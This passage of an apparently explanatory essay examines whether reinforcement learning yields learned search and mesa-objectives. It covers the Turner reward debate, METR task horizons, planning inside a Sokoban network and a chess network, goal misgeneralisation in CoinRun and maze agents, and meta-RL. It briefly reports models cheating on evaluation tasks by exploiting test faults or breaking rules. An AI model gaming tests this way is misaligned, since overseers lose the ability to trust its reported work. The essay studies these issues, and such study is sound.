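The two also disagreed about whether gradient descent could find such a policy if the network did not already represent reward. The reader pointed to GPT-3, an early language model, which somehow went from learning statistical associations between words to learning something like their meanings. Turner answered that GPT-3 was trained on the correct next word at every step, while an RL agent learns only from what it happens to try. A maze robot must distinguish exits from walls to move well, but it doesn't need to represent where in a computer's memory the reward is stored.

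Turner added an example in which an agent has learned to collect raspberries for a reward of 1 and then finds a maze containing a blueberry worth 100. If it never enters the maze, training can't teach it to seek blueberries. An agent that predicted that getting the blueberry would change its preferences might even stay out on purpose. Another participant objected that an agent able to predict this change could also predict the reward, and would go for the blueberry. The participant offered to bet that EfficientZero, an RL system that plans with a learned model, would do so.

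Who is right depends partly on the algorithm. Turner later added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which improve a policy without building a model of the environment to plan with. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in response to the essay, records an objection by the writer gwern that reward is the target of a broad range of RL algorithms. The objection is strongest for systems whose programmers built in a planner that ranks actions by predicted reward, but such a planner is not evidence that a system has learned to search.

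Turner's argument shows that the definition of an RL agent does not imply that it pursues reward, and that anyone who expects it to must explain how training would bring this about. The reader's reply explains this for one kind of case, in which the policy can predict the grader and the grader makes mistakes. Neither argument shows that a policy consists of habits. Turner expected RL to produce agents that "intelligently optimize" for things like putting rubbish away, and such an agent could well be a mesa-optimiser. He said in the comments that policies in the early and middle stages of training are probably collections of heuristics that different situations activate, but that the essay had not been arguing for this.

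### The predictions and current practice

Companies now build their most capable systems in stages that neither Shah's account of deep RL nor Turner's essay analysed. They first pretrain a network to predict a vast amount of text, most of it written by people. They then train it with RL on tasks such as repairing a faulty program. The model reasons in writing, runs commands, reads the results and decides what to do next, perhaps hundreds of times, before another program checks its work and assigns the reward.

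Turner argued that an agent would form other values before it could know what reward was. Pretraining weakens this argument, and he has since withdrawn it for language models. A pretrained model already has the concept of reward when RL begins, so RL could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. Turner still predicts that ordinary RL will not turn models into reward optimisers, and he does not count models' frequent cheating on tasks as evidence against this.

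Shah's account needs a larger revision. The best evidence on how far RL-trained systems have moved beyond short, familiar tasks comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of the tasks that they can complete, by a method explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an AI system's chance of success from that time. The curve has the form

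P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50% time horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h, the predicted chance is one half. If b were 1, a model with a horizon of 320 minutes would have an 80% chance on an 80-minute task and a 91% chance on a 32-minute one.

METR (2026) published these estimates in January, using 228 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity:

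| Model | 50% time horizon (minutes) | Confidence interval (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 3.5 | 1.6–6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 | 32–106 |
| o3 | 121 | 74–201 |
| GPT-5 | 214 | 117–480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 | 170–729 |

The horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake in its measurements. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. By then, the leading models were hard to measure because the suite had too few tasks they could not do.

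Individual time horizon figures are very uncertain. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the human times for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Fithian (2026) reports in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that difficulty for AI systems hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the measured horizon also depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model had cheated by exploiting faults in the test or breaking its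 rules.

METR's tasks are also tidier than most work: they are self-contained, have clear criteria for success, and can usually be scored by a program. Figures from companies' own work are lower. iXBT, a Russian technology site, reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours, up from 13%. OpenAI cautioned that its staff may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate how long a real research task an AI system can handle. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research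 institute Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of Epoch's employees.

Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the agent that Shah described in 2019. METR describes a typical long task as debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals problems that make sense only given what the agent has already tried. A fixed sequence of actions that worked in training would not help, so the models must at least combine what they have learned in new ways.

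It is less clear how much of this is due to RL. Pretraining gives a model knowledge of many situations that never come up during RL, so the wide competence may come largely from predicting text. The later gains do fit the pattern of RL training. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where RL is easy to apply because computers can easily check answers. Shah had said that plain deep RL would probably not be enough, and pretraining adds a lot to it.

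His data problem has shrunk for some jobs but remains for others. An AI agent is typically several times faster than a person on the software tasks it completes, and developers can run many copies at once, so they can collect many episodes of a day's programming. They can't do this for a year of running a company. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that RL is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), included work that calls for judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful.

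### Long tasks and internal objectives

METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. It does not measure how long the system works or how far ahead it plans, so a long horizon is not in itself evidence of a long-range objective. People rarely finish a day's work without keeping its purpose in mind, but a model with a five-hour horizon might finish a five-hour task in one hour by writing, on the first attempt, code that a person would have revised many times.

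Horizons can also grow without any change in how a model chooses its actions. If a task has 200 steps and a single mistake ruins the result, a policy that gets each step right 99.65% of the time completes it about half the time. If training halves the policy's error rate, it can complete 400 steps equally often. Its horizon has doubled, yet it may still respond to each step with a stored rule. This is a simplification, because real agents can recover from some mistakes. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes the growth in horizons partly to greater reliability, along with better reasoning, better tool use and a greater ability to adapt to mistakes. Better reasoning could involve search, and a measurement of task length can't separate the contribution of reasoning from those of the other factors.

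The environment can also guide a simple policy to a result. A coding agent might run the tests, read the first error message, apply the usual fix for that kind of error and run the tests again. The files preserve its progress, and the tests show what remains to be done. After 300 rounds the program works, although the agent never compared two plans or represented the finished program.

A different task could reveal whether an agent looks further ahead than this. Suppose the usual fix for the first error would cause three worse errors later, and a less familiar fix would avoid them. An agent that accurately forecast the consequences could choose the second fix from the start, while the error-by-error agent would apply the first and then have to repair the errors it caused. Choosing the second fix would be evidence of learned search, especially if the agent had never seen a similar trap in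 training. It would still be weak evidence of a lasting objective, because the user supplied the goal of repairing the program and could supply another the next day.

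## Planning found inside game-playing networks

Researchers have a better chance of finding out whether a trained network compares plans by studying game-playing networks than by studying coding agents, because they can examine a game-playing network's internal activity square by square and change it. The clearest evidence that deep RL can produce a learned search comes from a network with about 1.3 million weights that plays the puzzle game Sokoban.

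### Sokoban and the DRC network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can push only one box at a time and can never pull, so a box in a corner stays there and one careless push can make the level impossible. Whether the first push is good may depend on what the player has to do many moves later. The levels in this research have an eight-by-eight playing area, with four boxes and four targets.

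Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network to play Sokoban without giving it a planner. The network, a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), keeps a set of numbers for every square of the board and carries them over from one move to the next. Each layer updates a square's numbers from those of the square and its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The version that most later work examined has three layers and runs through all of them three times, called "ticks", before each move, so it computes nine layers in sequence per move. Its memory also lets it continue an unfinished calculation on the next move.

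Nothing in this design simulates a move or compares sequences of moves. The training method was a policy gradient with a critic. The agent usually gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level, 1 for pushing a box onto a target, and −1 for pushing it off again, with a small penalty for every step.

After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of levels that were not used in training. A large ResNet, a standard design from image recognition, solved 96%. Two designs with a planner's structure built in did worse. I2A, which runs forward simulations, solved 84%, and ATreeC, whose layers imitate a search tree, solved 57%. In this game, at least, a network could perform well without programmers building in the structure of a planner.

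Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, because they doubted that a definition should exclude a network that imitated a planner almost perfectly. They looked for three signs: success in new layouts, learning from little data, and improvement with extra computation time. A large stock of heuristics might produce the first two, but the third is more informative because extra time doesn't help a network that only looks up stored answers.

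To give the network extra time, experimenters show it the opening position repeatedly and ignore the moves it chooses. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024), a replication, found that six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and that the rate fell slightly beyond 16 steps. The gain was larger on levels with longer solutions. Even this is not conclusive evidence of planning, because information in a DRC spreads only a short distance at each layer. A network that relied on heuristics might also benefit from extra steps, which would give information about a distant wall time to reach the part of the network that represents the box.

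The network also seems to take extra steps to gain computing time. Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that it sometimes walks in a circle before making a push it can't undo, although every step reduces its reward. The plan their probes read from the network changed 60% faster during these circles than at other times. They then trained a network that could stand still for a smaller penalty than for walking. It spent about as many steps in circles as before but stood still for more of them, as one would expect if the circles serve this purpose.

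### Reading the planned moves

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went beyond behavioural evidence in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* by examining a network's internals. They trained their own DRC for 250 million steps, after which it solved 97.3% of new levels. They would count it as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on those evaluations.

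They guessed that the network stores its plan as a map of the board. For each square, the map would record the direction in which the player will next enter it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. Each fact has five possible values, the four directions and "never", which means not in the rest of the episode. The probe for each fact was a linear classifier that read only the 32 numbers one layer held for one square. It had 160 parameters, so it could compute little of a plan itself. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on another 1,000, which contained about 25,700 moves.

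Most squares have no further pushes, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), for which a perfect probe scores 1. For the direction "up", for example, precision (P) is the share of the probe's "up" answers that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of true "up" squares that it finds. For box pushes, the probes of the second layer scored between 0.91 and 0.93 on the four directions. A probe that read the contents of the same square from the board scored 0 on three directions and 0.31 on the fourth.

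The single-square board probe is a weak baseline, since one square contains almost no information about where a box will go. When both kinds of probe could also read the eight surrounding squares, the board probe scored about 0.4 and the network probe about 0.93. The network therefore holds information about future pushes that a linear probe doesn't recover from the nearby board.

The team also tested whether the network instead stores a list of its upcoming actions in order. Probes for the action a given number of steps ahead did only slightly better than probes of the raw board, even though they took a whole layer as input. The network seems to store its plan as a set of routes across the board, without the timing of each move.

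### How a plan forms

Bush and colleagues held the player still for five steps in each of 1,000 episodes and read the map after each of the 15 resulting ticks. Over those ticks, the map became steadily better at predicting what the player went on to do. If the map were the output of a stored response, it should have been more or less complete from the start.

The team could watch the routes develop in levels they had drawn by hand. Some grew outwards from a box and others backwards from a target until the two met, and routes for several boxes grew at once. This resembles parallel bidirectional search. Searching from both ends suits a network with little time per move, because two segments growing towards each other meet in about half the time one would need to cover the whole distance.

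Some routes also changed in ways that suggest the network was evaluating them. In one level, the first route pushed a box down a corridor to the nearest target. This would have blocked the corridor and left the player unable to get behind the box or reach another one. Over the following ticks, a longer, workable route replaced it. In other levels, walls appeared or vanished partway through, and the routes changed to fit the new layout. These examples only illustrate the behaviour, because the team chose them from handmade levels and did not report how often such corrections occur. A route can also change because the network received new information, even if it never scored two candidate routes.

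A set of 200 trap levels gives firmer evidence. In each, a box stands beside a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target earns an immediate reward but blocks the corridor. Without thinking steps, the network made this push and solved none of the levels, but with enough thinking steps the same weights solved the vast majority.

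### Changing the plan

To find out whether the network uses this map, Bush and colleagues edited it. A probe has a direction in the space of the 32 numbers for each of its answers, written w_k for answer k. If g is the set of numbers that a layer holds for some square, the edit is

g′ = g + w_k,

which pushes the network towards representing answer k there.

They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which the player could push a box to its target by a short or a long route. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. They edited the network's activations to write "never" along the short route at every step, and to write the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the network then solved the level the long way. For comparison, they made the same edits with random vectors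 of similar size.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe F1, player's direction of entry | 0.72–0.80 | 0.82–0.83 | 0.80–0.84 |
| Probe F1, direction of next push | 0.80–0.90 | 0.91–0.93 | 0.81–0.88 |
| Player takes the long path after the edit | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| The same with random edits | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box takes the long route after the edit | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
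| The same with random edits | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The F1 ranges cover the four directions and exclude "never". The success rates for random edits varied greatly between sets of random directions, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the comparison is less exact than it appears. But the edits specified only the first square of the long route, and the network supplied the rest. It behaved as a planner would after learning that the short route was closed. In the trap levels, such edits could also replace thinking steps, letting the network solve levels it would otherwise fail.

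Over the first 50 million steps of training, versions of the network with more readable maps benefited more from thinking time. Bush and colleagues found similar but more preliminary evidence in a DRC with nine layers and one tick, another with one layer and nine ticks, and a ResNet with no memory.

These experiments clearly pass the intervention test, one of the four set out earlier. They also show the network replacing one route with another, which is some evidence that it passes the test of alternatives, but they identify no quantity by which it ranks routes. Taufeeque and colleagues had looked for such a quantity in 2024, but their probe for the value of each plan did not work. They did confirm that a DRC has a plan that affects its behaviour, and another probe predicted box movements up to 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. But they saw no sign that the network held several plans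 at once, and the benefit of thinking time did not track how many positions a standard search algorithm would have to examine. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search and may simply refine a single plan.

### Path channels and how they extend a route

A year later, several of the same researchers reached a different conclusion by reading the network's weights instead of training probes. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied the DRC from the 2024 work, which had trained for two billion steps. It has three layers with 32 channels each, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. Many channels have a plain meaning. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means that a box there will be pushed to the right.

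The team calls these path channels. Of the 59 path channels, 20 are for boxes, 10 are for the player and 29 combine directions. Some cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves from ten to fifty steps ahead. The network can therefore store two pushes in different directions for the same square, one for soon and one for later. When the researchers erased the values that the path channels carried over from the previous step, the success rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

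The routes grow through small patterns of weights that the team calls plan extension kernels. Consider a box that might travel to the right along a row, and let v(x) be the activity of the "box right" channel at square x. Without the network's gates and its several copies of each channel, one update looks roughly like this:

v′(x) = s[a·v(x − 1) + b·v(x + 1) + e(x) − c·u(x)]

The first term copies activity one square to the right, which extends a route forwards from the box. The second copies it one square to the left, which extends a route backwards from the target. The term e(x) depends on what is on the board, and is positive beside boxes and targets, where routes start, and negative at walls and other obstacles. The last term subtracts u(x), the activity of rival directions at the same square, and s keeps the result within bounds. Other, weaker kernels pass activity from one direction's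 channel to another's so that routes can turn corners. Because they are weaker, a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

When the route runs into a wall, the wall contributes a negative value. The kernels that extend routes copy negative values as well as positive ones, so this value spreads back along the dead end and weakens it square by square. At the last junction, the direction that led to the wall weakens, and another can strengthen in its place. This serves the same function as backtracking in an ordinary search program.

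The team checked this by changing the negative value at one wall to a positive one. The dead-end path then stayed in the plan, and the network planned a route straight through the wall. Across 512 other levels, the same change kept the neighbouring part of a plan from fading in 85% of cases for the long-range channels and 49% for the short-range ones. The short-range figure may be lower because negative values in those channels also have other uses.

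When two routes are equally good, the network represents both at first. At the square where the box stands, the representation of each direction suppresses the others, so a slight difference in strength grows until only one route remains active, within a couple of moves. When the researchers removed the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active. This provided the evidence missing in 2024 that the network holds alternatives at the same time and has a process that selects between them.

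These structures also bear on whether gradient descent can learn search in small steps. The mutual suppression between directions appeared between about 10 and 19 million steps into training, less than 1% of the way through. According to Taufeeque and colleagues, it emerged in a different phase from the kernels that extend routes. Training seems to have assembled the parts one after another, which would be possible if each part was useful before the whole was complete. Four more networks trained from different random weights also developed path channels and extension kernels, so these structures are not specific to one training run.

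### Is the DRC a mesa-optimiser?

Taufeeque and colleagues say that the network is a mesa-optimiser and that their work settles whether mesa-optimisers exist. Their claim is best supported where it concerns search. The network generates possible routes, discards those that fail and selects among the rest, which is learned search in the sense used here. It learned this procedure through model-free RL, with no planner to imitate, so deep RL can produce more than habits.

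An explicitly represented objective is harder to find. The team's candidate is the activity in the path channels, which spreads from targets and obstacles and determines which route the network chooses, much as a value estimate would. To test what this activity measures, the team started the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one that would be 13 squares long when complete and one that would be 7. The network chose the longer route when each lacked its last two squares, but chose the shorter one when the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one two.

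So the network favours whichever route connects to a target first. The training reward subtracted 0.1 for every step, which makes long routes worse, but the path channels do not represent length. In ordinary levels this hardly matters, because a short route usually connects before a long one. The network has thus learned a proxy that matched the reward in training, but an experimenter can make the two diverge, although the effect here is harmless.

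It is debatable whether this amounts to the explicit objective that the 2019 definition requires. A chess program has a scoring function that a programmer could take out and replace. In the DRC, the preference for getting boxes onto targets is spread over many weights, some of which start routes beside targets, some extend them, and some select the first route to connect. Part of the selection is unrelated to outcomes, since the network breaks some ties by favouring "down" over "right". The network passes the ranking test with qualifications, because its activity decides between routes but is only loosely related to their quality.

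The fourth test is how the network handles new situations, and the DRC adapts well to new layouts. It copes with extra boxes, and when the 2024 team replaced its final layers with a probe that could handle any board size, it solved a level of 13 by 17 squares. It fails on very large boards because activity fades along a long route. Multiplying the relevant weights by 1.2 helped in one family of zigzag levels, raising the largest size it could solve from 15 squares across to 25. But in all these levels, the targets looked the same as in training, and putting boxes on them was still rewarded. Nobody has yet tested this network with the equivalent of a blue door or a red object that isn't a door, so its objective remains uncertain even though its search is fairly well understood.

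Much of the network's behaviour is also unexplained. 21 of its 96 channels have no label, though they seem to matter little. The team can't say how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no evident reason. The evidence also concerns only one design, whose layers match the game's grid square for square, which makes it unusually easy to draw routes on a map. Bush and colleagues say it is still an open question whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

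### Chess with and without search

Some participants in the 2019 discussion thought chess was the natural place to test heuristics against search. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, with 270 million weights on positions from ten million games. Stockfish, a conventional chess program that uses search, had rated the moves available in each position, and the network learned to predict these roughly 15 billion ratings. To play, it chose the move with the highest predicted rating. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster strength.

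This result refutes the idea that strong chess needs a tree search written by programmers, but it doesn't show that heuristics suffice, as the critic expected. "Without search" describes the program around the network, not the calculation inside it, which the team did not reverse-engineer. The network also learned through supervised training, not RL, to reproduce ratings that Stockfish had already computed by looking ahead. The title of a later version of the paper, *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, describes this better.

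Another transformer does appear to look ahead internally. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that combines a network with a tree search. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the tree search. They took positions in which one line of play was clearly best, and replaced small parts of the network's activity with activity from a slightly different position. Replacing activity on the squares where later moves of the line would land had an unusually strong effect on the network's choice of move. Some components carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe also predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

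In those positions, the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. That falls short of search, because following one forced line does not require comparing it with another. Bush and colleagues similarly say that the study did not investigate a wider capacity to plan. A follow-up, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025), reports that the network is sensitive to positions up to seven moves ahead, and gives some evidence that it considers more than one line. How far it looked ahead depended heavily on the position. The team that studied the DRC tried to isolate an internal score that ranks the lines, but neither chess study did so.

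Leela's training lies between RL and supervised learning. The program plays against itself, as in RL, but its network learns to predict the moves that a tree search selects. Training therefore directly favours networks that reproduce the results of looking ahead. The DRC was not trained on search results, so it is better evidence about what ordinary deep RL produces.

The test of new situations is also hard to apply to either chess network. Both receive the position but not the rules, so reversing the rules would presumably not show whether a network searches or relies on heuristics. The same problem arises with the tic-tac-toe players whose aim was fixed in advance.

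### Skilful pursuit of the wrong target

The DRC and Leela show forms of planning, but it is unclear what objective the planning serves. For other networks, there is evidence of an objective but no clear evidence of planning. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used RL to train agents on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

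The team calls this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the intended goal. "Reach the right-hand end" predicts the agent's behaviour better than "get the coin", so CoinRun provides some evidence on the fourth test. But, as with the maze robot that goes to red objects, a heuristic policy such as "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" could produce the same behaviour. The experiment did not examine alternatives, ranking or internal causes, so it can't distinguish a mesa-objective from a habit, though some people take it as a demonstration of mesa-optimisation.

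Langosco and colleagues also trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right-hand corner. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one such network in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. Depending on the layout, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers describe this as several goals that are active in different contexts. No single target predicts the mouse's behaviour in every maze, so the network does poorly on the fourth test if that test requires one stable objective.

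The study's evidence from intervention is stronger. The team found eleven channels that track the cheese's location. By altering activity in these channels, they could draw the mouse towards places without cheese, though only with partial control. The network therefore contains something like a changeable destination. This is compatible with search, since a planner needs a destination, but equally compatible with a rule that makes the mouse more likely to turn towards wherever those channels are active. The experiments did not find competing routes inside the network or scores attached to them.

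Among these networks, the maze solver comes closest to having an objective that an experimenter could replace, but even there the edit changes only where the cheese seems to be, not the mouse's disposition towards it. Similarly, the edits to the DRC change the route to a target but not the tendency to put boxes on targets. An edit to the DRC's objective might instead make it clear boxes off the targets while it extended routes, abandoned dead ends and looked ahead as competently as before. If a small, local edit could do that, it would be strong evidence that the network's search uses a separate objective. If it required retraining weights throughout the network, the search and its purpose would be one mechanism, and the 2019 picture of a general optimiser with an objective inside it would describe the network poorly.

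## Learning and searching over many steps

The Sokoban network can improve its route before it moves, because the whole board is visible from the start. In other tasks, a policy has to act to get the information it needs. A trained network with some form of memory can learn from what happens during an episode even though its weights no longer change. It can do this without comparing plans, though some researchers have taken the ability as a sign of mesa-optimisation.

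### How a network with fixed weights can learn

A two-armed bandit is a gambling machine with two levers, or arms. Suppose one arm pays 1 on 80% of pulls and the other pays 1 on 20%. Each episode uses a new machine, and the better arm is equally likely to be on the left or the right. A policy with no memory averages 0.5 per pull, because it can't use the results of earlier pulls to find the better arm.

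Now suppose the network receives its last action and reward as inputs and can keep one number, m, between pulls. It starts each episode with m = 0. It adds 1 to m after a win on the left or a loss on the right, and subtracts 1 after a loss on the left or a win on the right. It pulls the left arm when m is positive, the right arm when m is negative, and either when m is zero. Each result is four times as likely to point to the better arm as to the worse one, so the probability that the left arm is better is 4^m / (4^m + 1). This probability rises to 80% after one win on the left and 94% after a second.

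A simpler rule is to repeat a pull after a win and switch after a loss. This requires the network to remember only the last pull. The average reward on each pull shows how the rules differ:

| Policy | Pull 1 | Pull 2 | Pull 4 | Pull 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repeat after a win, switch after a loss | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Keep a count | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

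The counting policy improves during the episode even though gradient descent has stopped. Its weights contain the rule for updating m, and m stores what the policy has learned about this machine. Counting earns more reward over many episodes than the other two rules, so RL favours it if the network can represent it and gradient descent can find it.

No policy does better on this machine than counting. Counting is Bayes-optimal, which means it makes the best possible use of prior knowledge and the results so far. But it only adds or subtracts 1 and checks whether the total is positive. It does not forecast where any sequence of pulls would lead.

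### Meta-reinforcement learning

Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, is RL that produces a policy able to learn within an episode. The LessWrong post *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning* describes how a DeepMind group led by Botvinick, a neuroscientist, came across it. The group had trained recurrent networks on series of related tasks and noticed that the networks were learning by a procedure nobody had designed. In a 2018 paper, Wang, Botvinick and colleagues concluded that this happens if the system has a memory, RL trains its weights, and the training tasks resemble one another.

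Some of their experiments copied studies of animals and people. In one such study, monkeys chose between images on two screens to get juice, and the chance that each image would bring juice changed from time to time. A network trained on the same task performed about as well as the monkeys, and some of its units seemed to encode how much reward to expect from each option. The network kept improving within the task after the researchers froze its weights.

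Another experiment used bandits whose payoffs were stable in some periods and volatile in others. A simple learner might keep an estimate v of an arm's payoff and, after a reward r, change it to v + a(r − v), where a is the learning rate. If v is 0.8 and the next pull pays nothing, a rate of 0.1 lowers the estimate to 0.72, while 0.5 lowers it to 0.4. A low rate suits stable periods, when old results are still informative, and a high rate volatile ones. People adjust their learning rate in this way, and the network did too, with its weights frozen. By the end, its learning rate was very different from the one the training algorithm had used on its weights.

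The researchers also asked whether the learned procedure was model-based, meaning that it used predictions of where actions lead. In their task, each of two opening choices usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other's. Suppose the left choice leads, unusually, to the right choice's stage, and a reward follows. A policy that repeats rewarded actions will choose left again, whereas one that uses a model will choose right, because that is the more reliable way back to the rewarded stage. The network behaved like the model-based policy. But a stored rule such as "after a rare transition, reverse the usual response" could produce the same choices, so the experiment doesn't establish that the network looked ahead.

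### What the meta-RL dispute was about

The post described the result as a relatively clear example of mesa-optimisation, and as tentative evidence that training has a strong tendency to produce it. Nobody had intended to build a learner inside the network, and the three conditions are common. The post was popular on the forum, and some readers said it had changed their expectations.

Rohin Shah replied that the result followed from basic RL theory. When an agent can't observe everything relevant, the best policy depends on what it has seen so far, so a good bandit policy must try the arms and then favour the one that gives the most reward. Shah argued that people should expect RL to find a near-optimal policy for a simple problem, so they shouldn't change their minds when it does. Shah thought the result provided roughly zero evidence that the weights encode a search algorithm.

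His reasoning is clearer in terms of probabilities. A result supports the hypothesis of learned search to the extent that the result is more likely if the network searches than if it doesn't. If a well-trained bandit policy would adapt within the episode 95% of the time whether or not it searches, the likelihood ratio is 1, so seeing it adapt doesn't change the odds that it searches.

Hubinger agreed that the result was not new evidence, because it didn't reveal the network's internal structure. The post's writer found this hard to reconcile with the 2019 paper, in which Hubinger and colleagues had described such work as the closest that existing research had come to producing mesa-optimisers. But the two statements are compatible, because experiments can come closer than any others to producing mesa-optimisers without showing that they have produced one.

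The writer also pointed to a similar OpenAI project, in which a network learned to find its way out of mazes. The writer argued that it was difficult to imagine a network finding exits quickly and reliably without doing something one could reasonably call searching for them. Any agent that explores a maze is searching in the everyday sense, but it need not compare routes. A robot that always keeps a wall on its right can explore many mazes systematically without ever comparing two routes.

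Other readers disagreed about how simple the bandit policies were. One suggested that the network might usually pick whichever image had given the best rewards in the last ten steps, and otherwise pick at random. Another answered that meta-RL networks do better than such rules because they track all the relevant information in the results so far, as the count m does. *Meta-learned models of cognition*, a later article whose authors include Botvinick and Wang, supports the possibility of such learning by citing results that show meta-learning can produce Bayes-optimal learners. These results don't settle whether the networks search, because the counting policy is Bayes-optimal without searching.

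The units that seemed to encode expected reward are more relevant, because a network that estimates the value of each option and picks the highest is at least ranking actions. But choosing between two images using a record of past rewards is a very limited form of comparison, since the network doesn't have to generate the options or work out their consequences. Reading values from its units also doesn't show that those values cause its choices.

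### Mesa-search and mesa-control

In *Selection vs Control*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski distinguishes two processes that people call optimisation, and this distinction explains much of the disagreement. A selection process can examine many options and keep the best, as a chess program does with possible moves. A control process acts on the one situation it is in and can't undo its actions, as when a thermostat switches on the heating in a cold room. Demski notes that the 2019 definition of an optimiser covers selection but not control.

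A trained network is a mesa-searcher if it contains a learned selection process. It is a mesa-controller if it steers effectively towards some outcome, whether by search, simple feedback or memorised interventions. The bandit policy is a mesa-controller because it reliably moves towards the arm that gives reward, but there is no evidence that it is a mesa-searcher. The post's writer was impressed by the control, while Shah denied that there was evidence of search.

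Demski first took the meta-RL result as significant evidence of mesa-optimisation in existing systems. After the exchange with Shah, he thought it was only weak evidence, though he came to expect the problem to be common. He saw a spectrum from learning a task to learning how to learn, and expected AI systems to move further towards learning how to learn.

He used weather to illustrate the spectrum, which has no sharp dividing line. Suppose rain always lasts two days. A network that sees one rainy day and predicts another has simply learned this pattern. If instead rain is more likely to continue the longer it has lasted, the network's predictions will become more confident as the rain goes on, which looks a little like learning. If the patterns themselves keep changing, a good predictor has to work out which one currently applies, and it begins to resemble a general learning algorithm.

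In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Demski argues that a searcher and a controller that are equally effective are equally concerning, because the consequences are the same. He describes a continuum from brute-force search, through search guided by heuristics, to memorised strategies. This is a good reason for safety researchers to study controllers, but evidence of control still isn't evidence of search, and the two lead to different predictions. A thermostat can't devise a new way to heat a room when the boiler fails, while a searcher with an adequate world model might. It is also unclear why a network would memorise highly effective strategies for an objective that training had never rewarded. A learner that adapts within an episode falls between the thermostat and the searcher, since it can acquire new responses without computing them from a model.

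Theory shows that the best bandit policy must learn from experience, but Shah's argument leaves out that theory doesn't guarantee gradient descent will find that policy. The experiments showed that gradient descent could find it, at least for small tasks. They are therefore evidence that training can produce a procedure for learning within an episode, which is a weaker conclusion than the post drew.

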